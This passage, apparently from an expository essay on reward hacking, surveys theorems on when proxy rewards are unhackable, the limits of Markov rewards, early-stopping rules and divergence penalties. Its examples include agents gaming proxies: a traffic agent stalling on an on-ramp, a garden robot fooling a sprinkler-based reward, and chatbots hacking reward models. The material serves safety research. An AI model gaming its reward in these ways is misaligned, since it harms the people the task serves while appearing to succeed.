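The same paper gives a guarantee for models that are only slightly wrong. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any event at the next step. Let ε be the largest reversal that the designer will tolerate, measured in return. The model and reality cannot rank two policies in opposite orders by more than ε each, as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

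H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If δ is 0.01 and ε is 1, then H is 11. With γ at 0.9, the effective horizon is 10, so the guarantee holds and no reversal exceeds 1 point out of a possible 10. Raising γ to 0.99 lengthens the effective horizon to 100. The guarantee then no longer holds, and the same error in the model allows reversals of almost 50 points out of a possible 100.

This helps only if the model is nearly right everywhere, because δ is the largest error for any state and action. If the model is completely wrong about one action in one state, δ is 1 and H falls to 1 + ε. With ε still at 1, the agent could look only about two steps ahead. A model would contain this kind of error if taking over the processors never harmed the photographs in the model but always did in reality.

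### Nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies

The other option is to leave the environment unchanged and restrict the policies. Perhaps reversed pairs arise only among policies a competent agent would never follow, because they are bad at the task or behave too randomly. Skalse and colleagues considered both possibilities in a corollary to their theorem.

The theorem still applies if the agent is limited to policies whose return is within some fixed positive amount of the best possible. It also applies if the agent is limited to policies that, in each state, choose one action with a probability above some threshold below 1.

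The proof starts from the best policy and gives every other action a tiny probability. This barely changes the return, so the new policy and every policy close enough to it are still nearly optimal. The set of nearly optimal policies therefore contains an open set, and the theorem applies. The same argument works for nearly deterministic policies and for an agent that has to stay within a small distance of a trusted policy.

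The dishwashing robot illustrates both cases. Its narrow reward is 2 for washing quickly, 1 for washing carefully and 0 for waiting. The broad reward for the same actions is −1, 1 and 0. If the robot washes quickly 98% of the time and divides the rest equally between the other two actions, its narrow return is 19.7 and its broad return is −9.7. If it washes quickly 96% of the time, washes carefully 3% and waits 1%, the returns are 19.5 and −9.3. Both policies are within one point of the best narrow return of 20, and both wash quickly at least 95% of the time, but the policy with the higher narrow return has the lower broad return.

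Restricting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal by the broad reward would limit the harm from optimizing a narrow reward. But a designer would need to know the broad reward to identify those policies.

### A short list of policies

A finite set of policies contains no open set, so the theorem does not apply to it. The deterministic policies form a finite set because there are finitely many states, with finitely many actions in each. Skalse and colleagues gave a much more hopeful result for finite sets, their Theorem 2. In its original form, if at least two policies in a finite set have different visit counts, then for every reward there is a non-trivial reward that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it.

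The proof works by gradually changing the original reward into its negative. Every pair of policies that the original reward ranks must switch places along the way, and a pair has to tie before it can switch. At the first new tie, no pair has switched yet, so the reward at that point is unhackable with respect to the original, but the tie means the two rewards are not equivalent. The path also has to avoid trivial rewards.

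Suppose the dishwashing robot has only three policies: always wash carefully, always wait, and always wash quickly. If we start with the broad reward and raise the value of quick washing from −1, it ties with waiting when it reaches 0. The resulting reward gives one point per carefully washed plate and no penalty for broken glasses. The first three rows of the table show that this reward is safe for these policies.

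| Policy | Return, points for careful washing only | Return, broad values reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always wash carefully | 10 | 10 |
| Always wait | 0 | 0 |
| Always wash quickly | 0 | −10 |
| Careful 50%, quick 50% | 5 | 0 |
| Careful 40%, wait 60% | 4 | 4 |

The theorem guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but a designer's narrow reward may not be one. The robot's original reward for clean plates is hackable even on these three policies, because it ranks quick washing above careful washing.

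Joar Skalse, the paper's first author, has since played down the practical value of the result. The safe proxies exist essentially because a designer can change the true reward slightly without reversing the ranking of any two policies in a finite set, so such a proxy is almost the same as the true reward. With 20 states and two actions in each, for example, an agent has more than a million deterministic policies, which form about 550 billion pairs. Some of those pairs will usually be almost tied already, so the reward can change only slightly before one of them reverses. A designer would have to know nearly everything about the true reward to find a proxy this way.

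### The 2026 correction

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* showed that Theorem 2 fails for some finite sets. The simplest example has two policies, such as always washing carefully and always washing quickly. A reward that ties them is trivial, so every non-trivial reward ranks one above the other. Two non-trivial rewards therefore either rank the policies in the same order, which makes them equivalent, or in opposite orders, which makes them hackable.

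The same thing happens whenever the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. Suppose the robot can also wash carefully half the time and quickly the other half. A reward that gives more for careful washing ranks the three policies in one order, and a reward that gives less for it reverses that order. Any reward that ties two of the policies ties all three.

In the original proof, Skalse and colleagues mistakenly treated the two policies' visit counts as two separate constraints on a trivial reward. But a trivial reward only has to give both policies the same return, whatever that return is, which is one constraint. The trivial rewards therefore divide the space of rewards in two, with a non-trivial reward on one side and its negative on the other, so every path between them passes through a trivial reward. With three policies whose visit counts are not on one line, trivial rewards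 must satisfy two constraints, and a path can avoid them.

The corrected theorem requires that the visit counts not all lie on one line. The 2026 paper fairly calls the omission a minor oversight, since few realistic sets of policies violate this requirement. A corollary in the 2022 paper also needs correcting, because it is false for sets of exactly two policies. Under that corollary, a reward has a non-trivial simplification whenever it gives a different return to each policy in a finite set of at least two.

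### Which rewards can a designer simplify?

A simplification turns some of a reward's strict preferences into ties, but never reverses a preference or breaks a tie. This is close to what a designer hopes for when leaving details out. Skalse and colleagues found a test, their Theorem 3, for whether a reward has a non-trivial simplification on a finite set of policies:

1. Group together the policies that tie under the original reward.
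2. In each group, choose one policy and subtract its visit counts from those of the others. The differences are changes in behaviour that leave the return the same.
3. Count the independent directions among all these differences, and call the number t.
4. Count the independent directions in which visit counts differ across the whole set, and call the number d.

A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when t ≤ d − 2. The 2022 paper defines d as the number of independent visit-count vectors. This can be one too high, so the test would wrongly indicate a simplification for a set of two policies.

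For the dishwashing robot's three deterministic policies, d is 2. The broad reward has no ties among them, so t is 0 and a simplification exists, namely the reward for careful washing. If the owner valued waiting as much as careful washing, t would be 1 and the test would fail, because a simplification would have to keep that tie and add another, which would tie all three policies.

Rewards with many ties are therefore harder to simplify, because the simplification has to preserve every tie. How much harder depends on how varied the ties are. For example, a robot might be able to go around a table on either side before each of several chores. The choice of side may create a tie for every chore, but if it changes the visit counts in the same way each time, all those ties use up only one direction.

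An unhackable proxy doesn't have to preserve ties, so one can exist even when no simplification does. For example, the cleaning robot's two-room proxy breaks the tie between the attic and the kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues also worked through every case in a tiny environment. We can picture a robot that moves between a kitchen and a hall, choosing at each step which room to be in next. It starts in either room with equal probability, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. Its four deterministic policies are always going to the kitchen, always going to the hall, staying where it is, and switching rooms at every step. These policies can be strictly ranked in 24 ways, but only 12 of those rankings can come from a Markov reward.

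In this environment, a simplification can tie two policies, but tying three forces the fourth to tie as well. The designer also can't choose freely which two to tie. Suppose the order from worst to best is always going to the kitchen, staying, always going to the hall, and switching. Some reward ties the worst two and keeps the rest of the order, but no reward can tie the middle two and keep the rest, even if the designer doesn't care about the difference between them.

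### Infinite sets without an open set

Some sets of policies are infinite but contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues gave two examples, which we can translate into the dishwashing robot's policies. (Their text prints the same formula for both sets, but the caption of the accompanying figure makes the difference clear.)

In one example, the robot can either wash carefully every time or mix waiting and quick washing in any proportion. The narrow reward, for careful washing, gives the careful policy 10 and every mixture 0. The broad reward also gives the careful policy 10, and it gives every mixture 0 or less. The two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, so the narrow reward is safe even though the robot has infinitely many policies.

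In the other example, the robot can mix careful washing with either waiting or quick washing, but not both. The last two rows of the table belong to this set, and the rewards rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues did not find a general rule for which infinite sets are safe.

Many real agents may fall into this gap. A neural network's parameters determine its policy. If the environment has more states than the network has parameters, the policies the network can produce form a thin surface within the space of all policies. This surface contains no open set, so the 2022 theorem does not strictly apply.

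This should not reassure a designer much, because the gradient argument from the 2026 proof also applies to the parameters. To rule out a reversed pair, the gradients of the two returns would have to point the same way wherever neither is zero. This condition is easiest to meet with a single parameter, which can only go up or down. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* plots four comparisons between world models for a family of policies with one parameter, the probability of choosing a particular action in each of three states. In one comparison, both returns rise with the parameter, so the two models rank all the policies identically. In another, one of the models is trivial. The other two contain reversed pairs, even with only one parameter.

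## What if human values cannot be written as a Markov reward?

The theorem compares two Markov rewards. A reward for clean plates is clearly Markov, but nobody has written down a Markov reward for everything people value, and perhaps nobody could. If human values don't take that form, a critic can accept the proof and still reject the conclusion about values.

### The case that rewards can express any goal

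The usual defence is the reward hypothesis from Sutton and Barto's textbook, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. In 2021 Silver and colleagues proposed the related "reward-is-enough" hypothesis, that intelligence and all its abilities serve the maximisation of reward. This could be true even if no reward captured everything people value, so the defence needs the older hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what that hypothesis requires.

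They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are records of everything an agent observed and did, and between gambles over histories. The first four requirements are the standard axioms of expected utility theory:

- **Completeness.** Any two gambles are comparable, even if only as equally good.
- **Transitivity.** Preferences never run in a circle.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
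- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that satisfy these axioms have a utility function, which scores each history so that one gamble is preferred to another exactly when its expected score is higher. The designer can turn this function into a reward by giving the agent, after each step, the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history so far. But this reward can depend on everything that happened earlier, so it is not generally a Markov reward.

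A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step. Promises break the axiom. Suppose an owner would rather have the windows cleaned than the plants watered, unless the robot has promised to water the plants. Adding the promise as a first step reverses the preference, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do.

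Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences correspond to a Markov reward if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. They present this as neither a confirmation nor a refutation of the reward hypothesis. Their answer to the objection that people choose irrationally is that a person's goals can be consistent even when their behaviour isn't. That is fair, but it doesn't show that human values satisfy the axioms. The completeness axiom is doubtful if some people really cannot compare justice with mercy, and the fifth axiom fails for anyone who cares about promises, unless the state records them.

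### Goals that no Markov reward can express

Even some very simple goals cannot be written as a Markov reward. Suppose a robot puts away the house keys every morning and every evening, either on a hook or in a drawer. The owner doesn't mind which, as long as the keys always go in the same place. The two states, morning and evening, alternate whatever the robot does. If the robot is equally likely to start in either and γ is 0.9, each state has 5 expected discounted visits.

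Let M be the reward for an action in the morning and E the reward for an action in the evening.

| Morning | Evening | Return | Does the owner approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook | Hook | 5 × [M(hook) + E(hook)] | Yes |
| Drawer | Drawer | 5 × [M(drawer) + E(drawer)] | Yes |
| Hook | Drawer | 5 × [M(hook) + E(drawer)] | No |
| Drawer | Hook | 5 × [M(drawer) + E(hook)] | No |

The first two returns add up to 5 times the sum of all four rewards, and so do the last two. If both good policies earned more than both bad ones, the first sum would be larger than the second. So no choice of the four rewards can express what the owner wants.

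Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give the reverse of this example, in which the agent must take a different action in each state. They show that no Markov reward can express "always move the same direction" on a grid either. They also found an efficient method for deciding whether any Markov reward fits a given task in a given environment. They applied it to randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

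A similar sum explains why Markov rewards can produce only 12 of the 24 strict policy rankings for the robot that moves between a kitchen and a hall, although that robot's actions do determine which room it visits next. Whatever the reward,

½ J(always kitchen) + ½ J(always hall) = ¾ J(stay) + ¼ J(switch).

Both sides are averages, so the two policies on the left cannot both rank above the two on the right, or both below them. This rules out eight rankings, including any in which the owner's two favourite policies are always going to the kitchen and always going to the hall. The unequal weights rule out four more. For example, the order from worst to best cannot be always kitchen, switch, always hall, stay. The left side would then be less than halfway from J(switch) to J(stay), but the right side is three-quarters of the way.

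Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied three broader kinds of goal. The first combines several rewards, such as one for each member of a household. A single Markov reward can reproduce the combined ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes ranking policies by how the worst-off person fares, giving one person's reward absolute priority, or maximising one reward while keeping another above a minimum.

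The second kind involves caution about risk. Many people would prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model this by applying a curved utility function to the total, so that each extra point matters less than the one before. Skalse and Abate proved that if γ is at least 0.5, no new Markov reward can reproduce this curve for all possible sequences of states and actions. A new reward can only rescale the old totals or shift them by a constant.

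The third kind concerns what an agent could do, as in "you should always be able to return to the start state". A designer who knows the environment can list the states that allow a return and write a Markov reward for that environment. No single reward expresses the instruction in every environment, so the designer has to make a new list for each one, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to do.

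Combining people's values is also difficult if they discount the future at different rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount rate of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount rate of 0.9. Adding the two returns gives the following totals:

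- Play every day: 1.00
- Work every day: 3.00
- Play today, then work every day: 3.20
- Play for two days, then work every day: 3.18

The best plan is to take one day off. But an agent with no record of the past faces the same choice the next day and takes another day off, so it ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans. Pitis proved that the problem is general: no Markov reward can combine objectives with different discount rates, as long as each objective counts for something. The proof uses the axioms of expected utility and assumes that the agent's preferences today about tomorrow match those it will have tomorrow. It also assumes that the combined preference is neutral between two options whenever every separate objective is.

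A Markov reward can make any deterministic policy optimal. As Skalse and colleagues show, the designer can give 0 for the action the policy takes and −1 for every other action. A defender of the reward hypothesis might argue that this is all a reward needs to do. But the designer would have to know the right policy in advance, and training often stops short of the optimum. How a reward ranks imperfect policies therefore matters too, and hackability depends on that ranking.

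### What is left of the argument

If human values rank policies in a way that no Markov reward can match, Theorem 1 no longer applies as stated, so it doesn't prove that the narrow reward must conflict with those values. But the narrow reward is itself a Markov reward, so it can't rank all policies as human values do.

The general theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* only partly covers this case. It is stated for returns in Markov decision processes, but half of its proof should work for any objective that varies smoothly with the policy. That half shows that wherever the gradients of two objectives point in different directions, there is a pair of policies that the objectives rank in opposite orders. The other half extends agreement from a small region of policies to all policies, and it depends on special properties of returns, including their linearity in the visit counts.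 An objective without those properties might rise with the narrow return in one region and be flat in another.

The example of the robot and the cat suggests a simpler argument. Making the considerate robot slightly worse at washing turned its tie under the narrow reward into a loss, even though people still preferred it. The same step works whenever a slight change in behaviour makes only a slight difference to what people value, because their preference then stays the same.

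This is an inference, not one of the published theorems, but it doesn't require people's values to be a Markov reward, or even an expected utility. It assumes only that two policies do equally well on the task but people don't regard them as equally good, that the task can be done slightly worse, and that people's values have no sudden jumps. The argument also works for someone who can't compare justice with mercy, as long as they can compare the robot stepping on the cat with the robot not doing so.

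The condition about jumps matters. An owner might give clean plates absolute priority and consider the cat only to break ties. Even the smallest loss of plates would then outweigh any harm to the cat, so a reward for plates would never rank two policies in the wrong order. The reward would be unhackable without being equivalent to the owner's values. Hardly anyone has such values. If the cat comes first and plates break ties, the reward conflicts with the owner's values again, because the owner would give up any number of plates to protect the cat.

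### Thresholds

A more realistic exception is someone who only wants enough of something. Suppose the owner of the dishwashing robot cares only about clean plates and is satisfied once the expected return J reaches 10. The owner's values are then min(J, 10), the smaller of J and 10.

A policy with a higher J never has a lower min(J, 10), so the plate reward and the owner's values are unhackable. They are not equivalent, because the owner doesn't care whether J is 12 or 20. No other Markov reward matches the owner's values either. A matching reward would have to give the same return to every policy with J above 10. But the return of a Markov reward is linear in the visit counts, so if it is constant across a region of these policies, it is constant everywhere and can't reflect the owner's preference for a J of 10 over a J of 5.

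This pair is unhackable, although neither objective is trivial and the two are not equivalent. The theorem rules out that combination for Markov rewards. The theorem therefore depends on linearity, and its conclusion can fail for an objective that levels off.

But these values violate the independence axiom. The owner is indifferent between a robot with an expected return of 12 and one with an expected return of 20. If a coin toss decides whether the robot works at all, the expected returns become 6 and 10, and the owner prefers the second robot. Bowling and colleagues show that the axiom can fail similarly when a goal requires a minimum expected total of a second reward.

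Most people care about how many plates they actually get, not about an average over imaginary runs. If we apply a limit to each run separately, the exception disappears. Suppose points above 6 have no value, and the choice is between a certain 5 points and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The certain option is worth 5 and the gamble is worth 3, but the uncapped reward ranks the gamble higher, by 5.5 to 5.

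A designer might instead put the threshold in the narrow objective, hoping that a robot with a modest target will leave everything else alone. Let x measure how well the robot does its task and y how well it treats the rest of the household, each on a scale from 0 to 1. People value x + y, but the designer counts the task as done once x reaches 0.5.

| Robot | x | y | Task done? | Value to people |
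|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate but slow | 0.4 | 1 | No | 1.4 |
| Careless | 0.5 | 0 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Considerate and quick enough | 0.5 | 1 | Yes | 1.5 |

The threshold objective ranks the careless robot above the slow one, although people value the slow one almost three times as much. It also scores the careless robot and the last robot equally, so it provides no reason to choose the better one.

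The threshold removes the incentive to sacrifice y to raise x above 0.5. But if the robot can reach 0.5 only by neglecting the household, the threshold objective still favours neglecting it. The conflict arises because the objective omits y and the robot can change y separately from x. If y always equalled x, the threshold objective would never rank two robots in the wrong order.

### Putting the history into the state

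A Markov reward can express many goals it otherwise couldn't if the state contains more information. For example, if the state records where the robot last put the keys, the owner can give one point each time the robot puts them in the same place again. Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel and colleagues that uses the same kind of fix.

A record of the date would also help the agent that chooses between work and play. Seen from the first day, the value of play halves with each day of delay, while the value of work falls by a tenth. Play on the second day is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and work is worth 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. A reward that depends on the date can account for this change, so that the agent plays on the first day and works from then on. Pitis proposes a more general fix that adds one parameter for each objective.

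Language models take this approach to its limit, because the state is all the text so far. Each action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of one. The reward can depend on whether the last paragraph contradicts the first, or on whether the model has done what it promised earlier in the conversation, and still be Markov, because the current state contains the whole history. The learned reward models that developers use to score complete replies work this way.

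The drawback is the large number of states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Abel and colleagues restricted their study to Markov rewards partly because rewards that depend on the history become very hard to learn as histories get longer.

With a larger state, the expected return is still linear in the probabilities of a language model's replies. It is the sum, over all possible replies, of each reply's probability times its total reward. Moving one percentage point of probability from one particular reply to another always changes the expected return by the same amount, however complicated the reward is. The theorem therefore still holds in the larger Markov decision process, as long as replies have a maximum length.

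The same reasoning should extend to any values that satisfy the first four axioms, since these have a utility function over histories. Suppose we plot every history-dependent policy as a point, with its narrow return on the horizontal axis and its expected utility on the vertical axis. Because an agent can mix any two policies by tossing a coin at the start, the plot contains the entire line segment between any two of its points.

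If the points cover any area, some point lies below and to the right of another, so their policies are a reversed pair. Otherwise, all the points lie on a single line. If the line slopes upwards, the two objectives rank all policies identically, and if it slopes downwards, they rank them in opposite orders. If it is horizontal or vertical, one of the objectives is trivial. This is also an inference, but like the short proof by mixing, it relies only on averages being linear.

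Values that depend on the whole history can be written as a Markov reward once the state includes that history, so the theorem applies to them too. It doesn't cover goals that no average over histories can express, such as a limit on the expected return or priority for whoever has the lowest expected return. Even these goals conflict with a narrow reward if they vary continuously with behaviour and distinguish between two policies that do the task equally well.

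## Does a hackable reward have to do much damage?

Almost any narrow reward ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from people's values, but we can't infer from this alone how much harm to expect. One reversed pair is enough to make the reward hackable, even if the two policies are almost equally good or training would never reach them. Premise 3, that a hackable proxy is not safe to optimise, doesn't account for either possibility.

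Skalse and colleagues raise this objection to their own definition. A policy that solved climate change would wash fewer dishes than an ordinary dishwashing policy but do far more good, so the narrow reward and broad human values rank the two policies in opposite orders. But an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find the climate policy, so its low rank under the narrow reward is unlikely to do any harm.

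They add that a reversal is more worrying when the better policy is simple, because training may find it early. A robot might learn to wash carefully before it discovers quick washing. Its owner sees clean plates and unbroken glasses, decides that the reward works, and lets training continue. The robot then finds that quick washing earns more points.

Skalse and colleagues propose two ways to relax the definition. An approximate version would count a reversed pair of policies only if their true returns differ by more than some tolerance ε. A probabilistic version would count the policies the proxy ranks wrongly, weighting each by how likely training is to encounter it. The probabilistic version requires assumptions about the path training takes.

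The tolerance in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* differs in requiring both returns to differ by more than ε. The robot that steps on the cat beats a considerate robot by 10 to 9.9 on the narrow reward but loses by 2 to 9.9 on the broad one. With ε at 1, this pair counts under the approximate version from Skalse and colleagues (2022) but not under the 2026 version. A designer who worries about great harm for a tiny gain on the task should prefer the 2022 version.

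Some reversed pairs are less remote than solving climate change, because a small step in the direction n − b from any policy that gives every action some chance creates one. The danger depends on how common these nearby pairs are and how much damage they cause.

### How often and how badly two rewards disagree

The angle θ between the projected rewards n and b determines the answer to both questions, at least for small changes. Suppose the robot's visit counts change in a random direction. Only the part of the change that lies in the plane of n and b affects the two returns, and every direction within that plane is equally likely. The directions that raise the narrow return fill a half circle, and those that raise the broad return fill a half circle rotated by θ from the first. This leaves two wedges, each θ wide, where one return rises and the other falls, so a random change has this effect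 with probability θ/π (or θ/180 if θ is in degrees). The probability is the same among changes that raise the narrow return.

Moving by n − b lowers the broad return by 1 − cos θ. Since n − b has length 2 sin(θ/2), a step of length 1 in that direction lowers the broad return by sin(θ/2). For comparison, the best possible step of length 1 would raise it by 1.

| Angle θ | Random changes ranked oppositely | Broad return lost per unit step along n − b | Broad return gained per unit step along n |
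|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 6% | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 60° | 33% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90° | 50% | 0.71 | 0 |

Some steps reduce the broad return more than a step along n − b does. For angles θ up to 90 degrees, a unit step that leaves the narrow return almost unchanged can reduce the broad return by up to sin θ, which is 0.17 at 10 degrees and 0.87 at 60 degrees.

For the cleaning robot, a reward of 0.9 for the kitchen and 1 for each other room is 3 degrees from the true reward and ranks about 2% of random changes wrongly. Leaving out the kitchen makes the angle 35 degrees, and rewarding only the attic makes it 55. All three proxies are hackable, but the first is much better than the last.

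The dishwashing robot's original rewards are 120 degrees apart. Two-thirds of the random changes that clean more plates also make the household worse off. An agent that follows the steepest increase in the narrow reward does harm from its first step.

### When to stop training

When the angle between the narrow and broad rewards is below 90 degrees, optimizing the narrow reward helps at first, but Karwowski and colleagues explain why it can later do harm. The agent moves in the direction of the narrow reward, n, until it reaches a face of the solid formed by all possible visit counts, where it can't take some action any less often. It then follows the face in whichever direction still raises the narrow return, and moving this way may lower the broad return. Each further face turns the path further away from n, so the broad return becomes more likely to fall as training continues.

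In the milder version of the dishwashing robot example, quick washing only chips an occasional plate. The narrow reward for quick washing, careful washing and waiting is still (2, 1, 0), and the broad reward is (0.5, 1, 0). These rewards are 60 degrees apart. The robot starts by choosing each of the three actions equally often. It first replaces waiting with quick washing, and once it no longer waits, it replaces careful washing too.

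| Stage of training | Visit counts (quick, careful, wait) | Narrow return | Broad return, owner who minds chips | Broad return, owner who minds slowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| No waiting left | 6.7, 3.3, 0 | 16.7 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| End | 10, 0, 0 | 20 | 5 | 10 |

The owner who minds chips would like training to stop at the middle row. Karwowski and colleagues prove a theorem that tells a designer when to stop, given an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Divide the proxy return gained in a step of training by the distance that the visit counts move. Some true reward within the angle θ ranks the new policy below the old one exactly when this ratio is less than sin θ times the length of the projected proxy. Under steepest ascent the ratio never rises, so stopping the first time it falls below the threshold gives the best worst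 case of any point on the path. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round.)

The ratio equals the full length of the projected proxy on the robot's first stretch and half that length on the second. A designer who knows only that the angle is at most 60 degrees should stop when no waiting is left, because one half is less than sin 60°, which is 0.87. A designer who knew the angle was at most 30 degrees could train to the end, because sin 30° is 0.5.

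The last column is for an owner who doesn't mind chipped plates but hates having the kitchen occupied all evening, and so values the three actions at (1, −1, 0). This reward is also 60 degrees from the narrow one. The rule again stops at the middle row, and this caution leaves the owner with 3.3 instead of 10. The designer can't tell from the angle alone which owner the robot has.

Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in small simulated environments, including grids, a grid with a cliff, branching trees and randomly generated worlds. They drew two rewards at random, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending it with the other in varying proportions. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, the true return rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. That figure depends on how they chose the proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often a real designer's reward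 would fail. The true return fell less sharply for agents that gave little weight to future rewards.

Stopping early prevented the fall in every case, but on average it lost about 10% of the true reward in the random worlds, 20% in the trees, 30% in ordinary grids and 44% in the grid with a cliff. The median loss was sometimes much lower than the average, at about 0.1% in the random worlds. Losses were also smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

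If the designer's limit on θ is too high, training only stops sooner than it needs to, but a limit that is too low can be as bad as having no stopping rule. At 90 degrees, the rule still lets the agent train until it reaches the first face, but in the worst case the owner gains nothing from this.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

The angle gives equal weight to every possible change in behaviour, including changes that no sensible robot would make. Suppose people value each clean room at 1, but the cleaning robot could also burn the house down, which they value at −100. A proxy that rewards all three rooms correctly but omits the fire is 89 degrees from the true reward. That angle makes the proxy look nearly worthless, even though it would work perfectly well for a robot that never starts fires.

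The less strict test for hackability avoids this problem, because it compares the two rewards only on what a reference policy does, where their correlation must be above zero. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) defend this test by arguing that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true goal in situations they can picture. For example, average speed is a sensible proxy for good traffic flow when people are driving normally. In their traffic simulator, an agent trained to maximise average speed did far worse than the reference policy, because it stopped its car permanently on the on-ramp. Cars on the highway moved quickly, but those behind the stopped car could never merge.

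The damage occurred in a situation that hardly ever arises in normal driving, which suggests penalising an agent for straying from the reference policy. Let f and f₀ be the visit counts of the trained policy and the reference policy, each scaled to add up to 1. The chi-squared divergence between them is

χ² = Σ (f − f₀)² / f₀,

where the sum runs over all states and actions. It becomes very large if the trained policy often does something that the reference policy rarely does. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

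true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Each gain is the change in average reward per step compared with the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy.

The proof starts by putting both rewards in standard units and subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy. Under the reference policy, the remainder has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the visit counts can shift the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

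We can check this with the robot that chips plates. With its starting policy as the reference, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.5. Once the robot has stopped waiting, the bound guarantees that the broad return has risen by at least 0.9, and the actual rise is 1.7. At the end of training, the bound guarantees only that the owner is no worse off than at the start, and the broad return is back at its starting value of 5.

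This bound has the same form as the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues. If we treat r as the cosine of an angle, √(1 − r²) is its sine, and in both cases the proxy gain per unit of change must exceed that sine. But Laidlaw and colleagues measure change relative to how often the reference policy does each thing, so changes to rare behaviour count for more.

Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a language model to maximise a reward learned from people's judgements, and penalise it for drifting from the original model. They usually measure the drift by the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities. An action that the trained model takes 1,000 times as often as the original does therefore adds only about 7 to the penalty each time it occurs, compared with about 1,000 under chi-squared.

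The usual penalty also compares action probabilities rather than visit counts. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one reply to each prompt, but they can give different results over many steps. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, an agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's blood glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty on action probabilities, there is an environment where a policy can score higher than the reference policy on the penalised objective but lower on the true reward.

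The penalties were tested in five environments. In the pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political consequences of restrictions. In the diabetes simulator, it prioritized the price of insulin over the patient's health. The chatbot's proxy was a small reward model, and a larger model stood in for the true reward. In a toy garden, a robot could stand in a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

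| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | not run |
| Tomato garden | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

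Policies trained on the proxy reward without a penalty did worse than the reference policy in every environment. With the chi-squared penalty they always did better than the reference policy, though in the pandemic simulator the improvement was small compared with that from training on the true reward. The last column has no figure for the chatbot because Laidlaw and colleagues found that the larger reward model could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

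These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because each figure comes from the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength that way. Other strengths can do much worse. In the traffic simulator, a chi-squared penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave −54, nearly as bad as no penalty. In the diabetes simulator, the strongest penalty tested gave −113, worse than the reference policy. The theorem rules this out for a perfectly optimised objective, so the likely cause is that training optimises the objective only approximately.

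The guarantee can also help a designer avoid harm without proving any benefit. For any correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves on the reference by both rewards, but the bound never rises above zero. Quantilizers also rely on staying close to trusted behaviour. They choose at random among the better-scoring actions of a reference policy instead of maximising.

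### When a KL penalty is not enough

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a more basic weakness in the KL penalty. They treat the proxy reward as the true value of a reply plus an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds some level shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the level rises. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. If the error is heavy-tailed but the true value is not, this policy is in practice no better than the original model.

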